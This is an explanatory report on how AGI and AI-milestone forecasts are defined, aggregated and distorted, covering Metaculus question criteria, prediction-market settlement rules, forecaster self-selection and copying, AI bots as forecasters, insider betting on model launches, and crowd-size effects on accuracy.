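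Some people read the list closely enough to argue about which test will delay resolution. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was more worried about *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system, and bet 500 mana on No. That market links to the Metaculus question without listing its tests, and also requires industry experts to agree that the milestone has been reached. Another commenter refused to bet because of this requirement, saying that industry experts are biased.

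Readers of the forecasts are often less careful. The Decoder wrote that weak AGI should be able to do all the tasks that a typical college graduate can do easily, which is almost the reverse of the question's requirement that a typical graduate can easily do the four tests. The article also described the scale model of a Ferrari as "a car". The commenter at the AI Futures Project took the Metaculus date as the late end of a range for AGI, "presumably including" superhuman programming and self-improving AI, neither of which is on the list.

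Professional forecasters and question writers mix definitions too. FutureSearch (2026) compared the Metaculus community's AGI timeline with those of individuals such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who have their own ideas of what AGI is. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI* requires a system "comparable to a skilled human generalist", yet its background section cites the Metaculus median of October 2032 as a relevant estimate. These examples show that people who quote the Metaculus forecast go by the question's title, but they are weaker evidence about how the people who made the forecast read the question.

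Forecasters have a reason to read the criteria, since Metaculus scores forecasts on the criteria alone. But the scores for these two questions are a long way off. The weaker one is scheduled to stay open until 2200 if nothing resolves it, so someone who misreads it may not find out for years.

A forecasting contest at Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog, included a question on whether an AI-created song would reach a music chart. Even though the deadline was near, one entrant had trouble finding the criteria, and their estimates ranged from 5% to 80% depending on how much of the song a human could write or sing. Another reader explained that the criteria were one click away. If the song doesn't chart, a forecaster who read only the title and said 80% will score far worse than one who read strict criteria and said 5%.

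The gap between the two AGI medians, about three years in the latest listing, doesn't show whether forecasters follow the titles or the lists of criteria. People who read the lists would expect the model car to take longer than the video game, and people who read only the titles would expect "general" AI to take longer than "weakly general" AI. Forecasters' reactions to news that matters under only one reading would be a better clue. If a language model explored all 24 rooms of the video game tomorrow, forecasters should move their dates much closer if they follow the list, but barely react if they follow the title.

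A split-ballot experiment, like those used to study survey wording, would isolate the effect of the title. Organizers would show every forecaster the same four tests, but a random half would see them under the title "AGI" and the rest under "weakly general AI". None of the evidence above comes from such an experiment. Metaculus changed the title of the weaker question, but AI and the crowd were changing too, so comparing forecasts from before and after can't show how much the title mattered.

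The errors may also run in opposite directions on the two questions. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are already "weakly general" will forecast an earlier date for the weaker question than its untested criteria justify. On the stronger question, someone who thinks AGI means a machine that can do any job may forecast a later date than the criteria justify.

Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the stronger question won't deserve to be called AGI. That number means little, because only seven people had traded and the market's creator will decide by personal judgment. But the creator reasonably worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities of its own might still pass all four tests.

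### Why the median can jump between readings

When forecasters read a question in two different ways, their median forecast usually isn't a compromise between the two readings.

On date questions, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probability curves, giving more weight to recent ones. The median is the date at which this average curve reaches 50%. Suppose forecasters who follow the list spread their probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029, so their median is the start of 2028. Those who follow the title spread theirs evenly from the start of 2036 to the end of 2043, so their median is the start of 2040.

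If list readers hold 60% of the weight, the average curve gains 15 points a year from 2026 and reaches 50% in spring 2029. If their weight falls to 45%, the curve reaches only 45% by the end of 2029 and stays there for six years, because nobody expects the event between 2030 and 2035. It passes 50% in September 2036.

| Weight of list readers | Published median | Average of the two midpoints |
|---|---|---|
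| 60% | Spring 2029 | October 2032 |
| 45% | September 2036 | August 2034 |

The published date moves by more than seven years, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. The average of the midpoints moves by less than two years, but it falls in a period that both groups rule out. In practice the groups' curves would overlap, so the jump would be smaller and smoother.

A majority here means a majority of the weight. If all 1,800 or so forecasts on the weaker question still counted, the newest 57 would hold about half the weight, so a few dozen newcomers who had seen only the title could move the predicted date a long way. Forecasts made under the question's original title can have almost no effect. They remain active for 18 years by default, but the oldest 900 together would hold less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight.

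The quartiles don't show whether forecasters interpreted the question differently. A range from 2028 to 2036 could come from forecasters who read the question the same way but are uncertain, or from two confident groups with different readings. Two separate peaks in the full curve would suggest the second explanation.

### What other forecasts mean by AGI

Outside Metaculus, "AGI" covers events that have even less in common:

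| Forecast | What has to happen | Who forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests, including a video game | About 1,800 users | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general | Four tests, including a model car | About 1,900 users | November 2030 |
| Manifold, copy of the "general" question | The same four tests | 23 traders | 2036 (an expected year, not a median) |
| Manifold, yearly AGI markets | AI can in theory do any intellectual task a human can | Traders | None, since each year has its own probability |
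| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Superforecasters | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Experts and superforecasters | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the title and criteria of the stronger Metaculus question, so only the crowd and the method differ. Manifold's later date may not reflect a real disagreement, because an expected year is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date shifts a mean much more than a median. The Metaculus forecast gives a 25% chance of a date after October 2036, so its mean would also be later than its median of 2030.

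*Forecasting AGI* describes Manifold's yearly markets, whose definition mentions reasoning, planning and learning from experience. It suggests that differences between Manifold and Metaculus may come from their criteria, and finds Manifold's definition closer to what AGI means but more subjective. That subjectivity leaves more to whoever resolves the market. Metaculus' tests are easier to judge but may not capture what AGI means.

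The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament made Nick Bostrom the judge of whether AGI existed, instead of writing a test for it. The median superforecaster gave about a 20% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050 and about a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI with vast economic effects, by 2070. Largely the same people therefore thought transformative AI by 2070 was less than a fifth as likely as Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, despite the 20 extra years.

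LEAP's definition is the most detailed. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute described a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

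A footnote in the same post gives a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession with 1,000 members, AI would have to beat the best member to meet this definition, but only roughly the 100th best to meet the main one. The footnote's definition is easier in one respect, because AI doesn't have to meet it in every occupation. The forecast is therefore ambiguous when quoted without its definition.

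The Metaculus date of November 2030 and the LEAP date of 2050 come from different populations using different definitions of AGI, so the 20-year gap doesn't measure how much more cautious experts are than the crowd. Metaculus requires a robot and four demonstrations, while LEAP excludes physical work but requires success in every occupation at a limited cost. LEAP's date also depends on a majority vote of its panel and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The LEAP survey closed in May 2026, before the latest drop in the Metaculus median.

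Comparisons within one survey are more useful because everyone answers the same question. In LEAP, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their conditional medians were only three years apart. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, experts gave transformative AI a 16% chance by 2070, about four times the superforecasters' 3.8%. Who is asked can therefore matter a lot or very little. Neither survey included a random sample of Metaculus users, so we can't tell from them how much of the 20-year gap is due to who was asked.

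### Markets on the "best AI model"

The same problem affects markets that close within weeks. Every month, Kalshi and Polymarket offer contracts on the top AI model. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), both settle on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. A model can lead Arena's separate coding leaderboard, or be the best choice for research, without affecting how either market settles.

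Both exchanges use the leaderboard with "style control" removed. This is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more correct. Someone who checks Arena with the adjustment on may see a different leader from the one used to settle the contracts.

Other rules differ between the exchanges. For December 2026 they are:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
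|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | A model | A company |
| Time of the check on December 31 | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Main measure | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| First tiebreaker | Higher Arena score | Higher Arena score, including unrounded values |
| Further tiebreakers | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of the companies |

Models with close scores can share first place on Arena because its ranks allow for uncertainty in the scores. On November 24, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528. If they shared first place, Kalshi would break the tie in favor of Carbon because of its higher score, while Google would win on Polymarket whichever of the two came first.

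In a closer tie, the two exchanges could declare different winners. Suppose an Anthropic model and a Google model both show 1,540 points, but their unrounded scores are 1,539.8 and 1,540.3. Polymarket would pay traders who bet on Google. If Kalshi used the rounded scores, it would pay those who bet on the model with more votes, which might be Anthropic's. If the unrounded scores were also equal, Polymarket would break the tie alphabetically and pay those who bet on Anthropic.

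Polymarket and Kalshi settled differently in October 2026. Google won on Polymarket, but all three of Kalshi's listed models lost, because Kalshi doesn't list every model that could finish first. All of Kalshi's listed models also lost in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket. In the other 12 months from August 2025 to October 2026, Kalshi's winning model belonged to the company that won on Polymarket.

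Adding up Kalshi's prices for a company's models doesn't give a forecast for the company. If two listed Claude models trade at 20% and 30%, Anthropic's chance may be higher than 50%, since an unlisted Claude model could win. Polymarket's price of about 97% for Google on November 24 was a forecast that some Google model would lead one leaderboard at one moment at the end of the month. Quoting it as a 97% chance that Google has the best AI would misstate what traders bet on.

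Traders have a strong reason to learn these rules, because a mistake costs them money within weeks. A trader who thinks the two exchanges disagree about Google might buy Yes on Carbon at Kalshi and No on Google at Polymarket, expecting a win on one bet to cover a loss on the other. Both bets lose if Argon finishes first.

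## Who takes part, whom they copy and what insiders know

A crowd forecast depends on who answers the question, even when everyone reads it the same way. Forecasters on a platform choose which questions to answer, and people who expect fast AI progress may be more eager to answer questions about AI than people who expect little progress.

### Who chooses to answer

Suppose that among 100 users of a site, 40 expect a milestone before 2030 and 60 expect it later. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second answer, the site receives 24 early forecasts and 12 late ones. The median falls before 2030, although most users expect a later date. Attracting ten times as many forecasters in the same way wouldn't change this.

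The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 had an unusual set of respondents. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

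The 2023 survey of AI researchers used the same definition of these machines, but its combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2047. The two surveys took place more than a year apart and may have asked for the date in different ways, so differences in who answered may not explain the whole 17-year gap.

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and the two groups forecast 2025 about equally well. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-selection did not do a lot of harm, since otherwise the group with short timelines should have done clearly worse.

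This is evidence against the idea that enthusiasts forecast badly and make the crowd less accurate. The make-up of a crowd may still matter, because people with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. If one group forecasts 60%, another forecasts 40% and the result is 50%, both groups are equally accurate, but a crowd with too many members of either group will miss in that group's direction. The comparison also included only AI Digest readers and covered only one year, and someone who is right about next year's test scores can still be decades off about AGI.

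A person's AGI date is also a poor guide to their other forecasts. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, partly because he thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. A crowd of people who share his view could forecast both late AGI dates and high benchmark scores. The AI Digest respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, but they forecast too little revenue for AI companies, which is the opposite of the error we would expect from self-selection.

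### How much work forecasters do

Another complaint is that many people on Metaculus put little work into each forecast. One experienced forecaster gave the site's AI forecasts little weight for this reason, arguing that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. This person guessed that fewer than one in five of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading one long report on AI risk. The subject came up because a small group of successful forecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, while the Metaculus forecast was 2 to 2.5%.

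One member of that small group ranked tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard, yet he was only about as accurate as the crowd. His defenders said he would have beaten the crowd if he had answered fewer questions. The retired Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records, also did little better than the ordinary median.

These records cover every subject on the site, and most of the questions were settled within a few years. Someone making a quick election forecast can rely on polls, but AGI forecasters have nothing comparable. Hurried forecasters may also all take the same shortcut, the easiest being to copy the number already on the screen.

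### Copying the crowd

Suppose five people estimate when a milestone will arrive. Then they see the median, 2034, and each moves halfway toward it:

| Forecaster | Own estimate | After seeing the median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2031 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 |
| C | 2034 | 2034 |
| D | 2040 | 2037 |
| E | 2048 | 2041 |

The range shrinks from 20 years to 10, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Someone who saw only the last column would think the crowd was fairly sure of a date by 2041, even though one of its five members had expected 2048.

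Copying can also make an early mistake last longer. Suppose the first five forecasters on a yes/no question all say 20%. Thirty more people arrive in three groups of ten. Each privately believes 40% but publishes a number halfway between that and the displayed median. Under Metaculus' weighting, which favors recent forecasts, the site shows 30% after the first group, 35% after the second and 37.5% after the third. If the newcomers had ignored the display, it would have shown 40% after the first group. With copying, an unweighted median would have reached only 35% after all three.

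A forecaster who knows little about a benchmark will usually score better by moving toward the crowd's median, but the crowd then loses whatever that forecaster did know. Markets are partly protected from this because a trader who accepts the current price has no reason to trade and so doesn't move it.

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If k forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and at 0.3 they are equivalent to about three. If copying raised the correlation to 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two.

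Experiments can separate copying from ordinary agreement by controlling who sees other people's answers. According to Spiro, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that seeing others' estimates can make opinions less diverse and the combined estimate worse. To measure this effect on forecasts of AI milestones, a platform could hide the median from a random half of its forecasters until they had answered. If those who saw the median gave forecasts that were more alike but no more accurate, copying would be the likely reason.

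### Did forecasters start to copy language models?

Forecasters can also copy from outside the platform. If thousands of people ask the same few chatbots before they forecast, the crowd could repeat the chatbots' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this effect in three studies of yes/no Metaculus questions on all subjects, not only AI.

In the first study, Spiro tested whether different models make the same mistakes. Spiro gave 568 resolved questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and subtracted each outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast to measure the errors. All three models overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the crowd, with Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.084. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Because the models might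 have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro also calculated the correlation without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and it hardly changed.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. By the formula above, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

But this measure partly builds in a high correlation, because every forecaster's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Two people who independently picked probabilities at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the questions resolved Yes. The models probably do share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text, but 0.77 is weak evidence of it. The comparison with people is also doubtful unless the human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from similar yes/no questions.

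In the second study, Spiro tested whether the crowd moved toward the models after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For 179 questions that were open at the time, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 1, 2022 with the first one after February 1, 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models. The correlation between its shift and its gap from the models was 0.20, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007).

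The crowd could have moved toward the model's forecast without consulting a chatbot. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30% chance, a model later gives it 70%, and the event happens. If news that makes the event more likely raises the crowd's forecast to 35%, the crowd has moved closer to both the model's forecast and the actual outcome. Models are right more often than not, so this will happen on many questions even if nobody copies them.

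Spiro therefore fitted a regression that explained each shift by two distances, from the crowd's old forecast to the outcome and from that old forecast to the models' forecast. On average, the crowd moved about 6% of the way to the outcome, a clear effect. It moved only 2.3% of the way to the models' forecast, which was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). In the example, movement toward the outcome would add 4.3 points to the crowd's forecast, and movement toward the model would add 0.9.

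This result doesn't rule out copying. The 95% confidence interval for the models' influence runs from −2.7% to +7.3%, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. By the usual calculation, a reliable test would take about 1,300 questions, rather than the 500 Spiro suggests.

The study's dates limit what it can show more than its sample size does. The second forecast came from early 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for more than two months. The models in the study came out later, so forecasters couldn't have asked them. At most, the study shows that the crowd did not quickly adopt the answers of early chatbots.

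The third study compared the pattern of errors across five subjects, including technology, health and geopolitics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the same kinds of events as the models, and the correlation between their average errors was 0.87. On questions that resolved afterward, the correlation was −0.28. If people had been copying the models, the patterns should have become more alike. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text.

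This evidence is thin, as the technology questions show. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts on these questions were 25 points too high on average, nearly the same as the models'. Afterwards, they were 8 points too low. But the first period had only 16 such questions and the second had eight, so a few surprising outcomes could have pushed the errors of people and models up together. The drop from 0.87 to −0.28 was not unusual in a permutation test, which checks how often random shuffling produces a similar change.

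### AI systems as forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems were also making forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the site runs major models on most of its open questions and offers $175,000 a year in prizes for bots. Metaculus counted 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament, 111 of them from outside developers. They answered 297 questions and still narrowly trailed the site's professional forecasters.

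AI systems also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on current events. In summer 2025, a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future (2026) reported that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's cup, including first. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test.

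AI systems trade for profit on prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories come from winners, so they don't show how many AI traders lost money, but they leave little doubt that AI systems can move prices.

It is hard to tell how much of a published forecast comes from AI. Metaculus compares its tournament bots with a "human community prediction", but that number includes forecasts from people who ask a chatbot before they answer. *Telling the Future* says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

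More accurate participants don't always make a more accurate crowd. Suppose 100 people forecast a benchmark score and each is typically off by 20 points, while each of 100 bots is typically off by 10. If the correlation between errors is 0.1 for the people and 0.8 for the bots, the people's average will typically be off by 6.6 points and the bots' by 9. But if the correlation for the people is 0.3, their average will typically be off by 11 points, which is worse than the bots' average. So replacing people with bots may improve a crowd's forecast or harm it, depending on how much the people were copying each other.

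### Bets by people who know the answer

Employees of an AI company may know the release date of its next model, so they don't need to copy other forecasters, who are guessing.

In early December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. In November, an account called AlphaRaccoon made over $150,000 by predicting the launch window of Google's Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*.

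A winning bet can be luck rather than inside knowledge. If 1,000 accounts each guess five release dates at even odds, about 31 will get all five right by chance, so investigators also look at other signs. The data company Unusual Whales considered each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, many of them on the release dates of OpenAI products such as Sora and GPT-5, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which cites a WIRED report. Dubach writes that a separate AI-driven search found accounts that were "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, including at least one that traded nothing else.

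WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating them and finding that they had used confidential information on prediction markets. The company did not disclose the employee's name or trades.

### What companies, platforms and regulators have done

OpenAI says its policies forbid employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information found that more companies were extending their stock-trading rules to cover prediction markets.

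In May 2026, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo, who they say was behind AlphaRaccoon. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's internal information and made about $1.2 million. The charges concern bets on Google's list of the year's most popular searches, not the Gemini bets. Fortune (2026) reported that Google put Spagnuolo on leave and that Polymarket said it had worked with the authorities.

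Trading on private information isn't always illegal. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, lets farmers trade grain contracts on what they know about their own crops. Its rule against insider trading applies only when someone breaches a duty, such as an employee's promise of confidentiality. So an engineer who bets on an employer's secret launch date may break the law, but a stranger who overhears the date in a restaurant can generally bet on it legally.

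The CFTC filed its own complaint alongside the criminal case. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains that prosecutors treat Spagnuolo's bets as swaps, a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was only gambling.

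That autumn, a judge considered a similar argument from a US soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation in Venezuela. She let the charges stand but left the question of whether his contracts were swaps for trial, as Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains. The answer depends partly on whether an event has economic consequences, which prosecutors may find easier to show for a product launch than for a military raid.

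Before these cases, the two big exchanges had very different rules. Kalshi banned insider trading, checked customers' identities and had completed more than 200 investigations in a year. Polymarket's international site accepted anonymous crypto wallets, and its terms of service in early 2026 did not mention insider trading. By June, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described a race among the platforms to curb insider trading.

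On November 23, 2026, the CFTC published a rule on how exchanges and brokers must report trades in event contracts. Its accompanying guidebook covers information that identifies traders, which could make insiders easier to find. But National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* notes that some of the requirements won't take effect before July 26, 2027.

### Why an insider's trade can mislead

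Some people welcome insiders because their trades make prices more accurate. Gizmodo wrote that the platforms had courted them as a "signal" in the noise. Suppose the public gives a model a 30% chance of release by Friday. An engineer who knows the launch is set for Thursday buys Yes until the price reaches 85%. If the launch goes ahead, the market's Brier score for that forecast improves from 0.49 to 0.02.

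The price is now a very poor measure of public opinion, though. A journalist who writes that traders see an 85% chance of a release is reporting what one engineer knows, while most of the public may still put the chance at 30%. Other traders may copy the engineer's bet without knowing the reason for it. Some already run bots that follow suspected insiders, and Dubach mentions one that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 during the events in Venezuela.

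Insiders also make a market's record a poor guide to the accuracy of its other forecasts. If they correct the price in the last few days before each AI launch, the market will seem very good at predicting launches. But no employee knows when AI will reach a milestone ten years away, so that record doesn't show how well the market can predict such a milestone. An analyst could reduce the problem by scoring prices from several months before each launch, when fewer people know the date.

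Too many insiders can also drive everyone else away. Suppose a market maker, a trader who always offers to buy and sell, thinks a release is 50% likely. Ten of the market's 100 traders know the answer, and the other 90 buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, the ten insiders and half of the others will want to buy Yes, which makes 55 buyers. If it isn't, only 45 people will want to buy. A request to buy therefore raises the market maker's estimate to 55%, so it must charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay only 45 cents to someone who wants to sell.

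Ordinary traders now lose five cents on an average trade. If 60 of them give up, the ten insiders make up a quarter of those who remain, and the market maker has to charge 62.5 cents and pay 37.5. The wider gap between these prices drives out more ordinary traders, which widens it again. The economist Eric Zitzewitz says that prediction markets need "loads of uninformed investors" to work, since insiders' knowledge can't affect the price if nobody will bet against them.

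## How few forecasters or little trading affect accuracy

As traders leave a market, its price depends more on the few who remain. A forecasting site has a similar problem when few people answer a question, or when most of them stop updating their forecasts. Low participation adds noise because fewer individual errors cancel out. It can also let a bias persist, because there may be nobody with enough knowledge or incentive to correct it.

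### How much averaging can remove

Let s be the typical size of one forecaster's error (its standard deviation) and r the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. To get the variance of the average of N forecasts, add N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s², then divide by N². This simplifies to:

s² [r + (1 − r)/N]

Only the second term shrinks as more people join. The table shows the result for forecasts of a benchmark score with s = 20 points and r = 0.3, the top of Spiro's range for human forecasters. In the last column, all the forecasters also share a bias of 10 points. This adds 10² to the average squared error, whatever the size of the crowd, but doesn't change the variance. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

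| Forecasters | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, 10-point shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 22.4 points |
| 5 | 13.3 points | 16.6 points |
| 25 | 11.5 points | 15.2 points |
| 100 | 11.1 points | 14.9 points |

Without the bias, even an infinite crowd would be off by about 11 points, so the first five forecasters provide about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Increasing the crowd from 25 to 100 forecasters reduces the typical error by less than half a point. If the errors were independent (r = 0), the same increase would cut it from 4 points to 2.

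The shared bias doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. It accounts for a fifth of one forecaster's squared error and almost half of the squared error of a crowd of 100.

Better forecasters can help more than extra ones. Ten people with s = 12 and the same correlation would typically be off by 7.3 points, compared with 11.1 for the hundred people above. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compares prediction markets with polls of forecasters, recommends small, select crowds for a similar reason. On Metaculus, groups of 20 or more of the best forecasters reliably beat everyone else combined, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

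### Crowd size and accuracy on Metaculus

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions about benchmark scores, computing power and similar quantities. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. The log scores of the forecasts at closing time did not correlate with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question.

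This roughly matches the formula's prediction. With the numbers above, going from 25 to 100 forecasters would raise the average log score by a few hundredths. The scores of individual questions in the tournament often differed by more than a full point, so 69 questions are too few to detect such a small gain. The result also isn't evidence about crowds of five or ten, because the tournament had none.

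The relationship between the number of forecasters and accuracy is similarly unclear for yes/no questions about AI. In March 2023, across 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions on all subjects, questions with more forecasters had slightly better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.08). Among the 33 AI questions, the correlation was +0.07, but with so few questions the true value could plausibly be between about −0.3 and +0.4.

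A wider analysis, Charles Dillon's *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* for Rethink Priorities, found signs that more forecasters improve accuracy. It covered 626 yes/no questions that ran for less than a year, and used the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before most of the news that would settle it had come out. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. At that rate, going from 8 to 128 forecasters would improve the score by 0.048, about the difference between a calibrated forecast of 73% and one of 82%. But the 95% confidence interval for each doubling ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002.

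Popular questions may simply be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as their crowds grew. For 163 questions that ended up with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average scores were:

| Forecasters so far | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came by the eighth forecaster. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. He also checked whether later forecasters were copying the median, which would have narrowed the range of forecasts. He saw little sign of copying, since the middle half of forecasts covered about 21 percentage points with both 8 and 32 forecasters.

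This comparison looks at the same question at different times. The 32nd forecaster may have read news that came out after the second made a forecast. Part of the improvement in the table would have happened even if only the first two forecasters had taken part and kept updating their forecasts.

A later analysis tried to avoid this by drawing crowds at random. It used questions with at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their life. For each question, the analyst drew 5,000 random samples at each of several crowd sizes, starting at five people, and computed the Community Prediction each sample would have produced. Scores improved by a roughly constant proportion each time the crowd size doubled. They also became much less erratic as crowds grew to about 30 forecasters, with little change beyond that.

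A larger sample of forecasts may do better because it is more up to date. If 10% of the forecasts came after an important piece of news, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of missing all of them. A sample of 50 almost always includes some, and Metaculus gives those newer forecasts extra weight. On one question, the newest forecasts were the worst, and larger samples scored worse than small ones.

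A survey could separate the effect of having more forecasters from the effect of having more information, because everyone answers within the same few weeks. The organizers of a panel such as LEAP could draw random groups of 5, 20 and 80 members, who would all have had access to nearly the same information, and compare the groups' scores.

AI questions on Metaculus had an average of 104 forecasters in March 2023, compared with 88 for all subjects. The number of forecasters varies more with the type of question than with its subject. Among questions from 2019 and 2020, Dillon found a median of 75 forecasters on yes/no questions and 38 on those that asked for a date or a number.

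### Old forecasts in a large crowd

A question's page can list many forecasters even when few of them have looked at it lately. Suppose 200 people have forecast a 20% chance that an AI system will pass a test. Then a lab publishes a surprising result, and everyone who reads about it changes to 60%. Under Metaculus' weighting, the newest 18 of 200 forecasts hold just over half the weight. The page reports 200 forecasters throughout, but its forecast stays at 20% until the 18th person updates, then jumps to 60%.

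Real forecasts vary more, so the published number would move in smaller steps. But the example shows why the number of forecasts made since the last important news is more informative than the total. On a five-year question, Metaculus keeps a forecast for six months by default, and AI can change a lot in that time.

Forecasts that nobody revises become biased when developments keep differing from expectations in the same direction. If new models repeatedly beat expectations, the old forecasts will be too low, or their dates too late. They will err the other way if progress repeatedly disappoints.

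Giving recent forecasts more weight makes the crowd forecast more current and adds only a little error. On date questions, where Metaculus averages the forecasters' curves, 100 forecasts weighted this way remove about as much noise as 34 with equal weights. If individual forecasts have a typical error of 20 points (s = 20) and the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3 (r = 0.3), the weighting raises the crowd's typical error from 11.1 to 11.3 points.

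### How far a small order moves a price

A market's forecast depends less on how many people have traded than on how much money it takes to move the price. The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Depth is the amount traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price.

Suppose a Polymarket question about an AI milestone has these offers to sell Yes shares, and the best offer to buy is 38 cents:

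| Price of a Yes share | Shares for sale | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 42 cents | 100 | $42 |
| 46 cents | 150 | $69 |
| 52 cents | 250 | $130 |
| 60 cents | 400 | $240 |

Polymarket shows 40%, the midpoint between the highest bid of 38 cents and the lowest offer of 42 cents. A trader then spends $241 to buy every share offered below 60 cents, which widens the spread to 22 cents. Polymarket shows the last traded price when the spread is wider than 10 cents, so the forecast becomes 52%. If someone then sells a single share for 38 cents, the forecast drops to 38%. In a market with 50 times as many shares at each price, $241 would buy only some of the shares at 42 cents, and the site would still show 40%.

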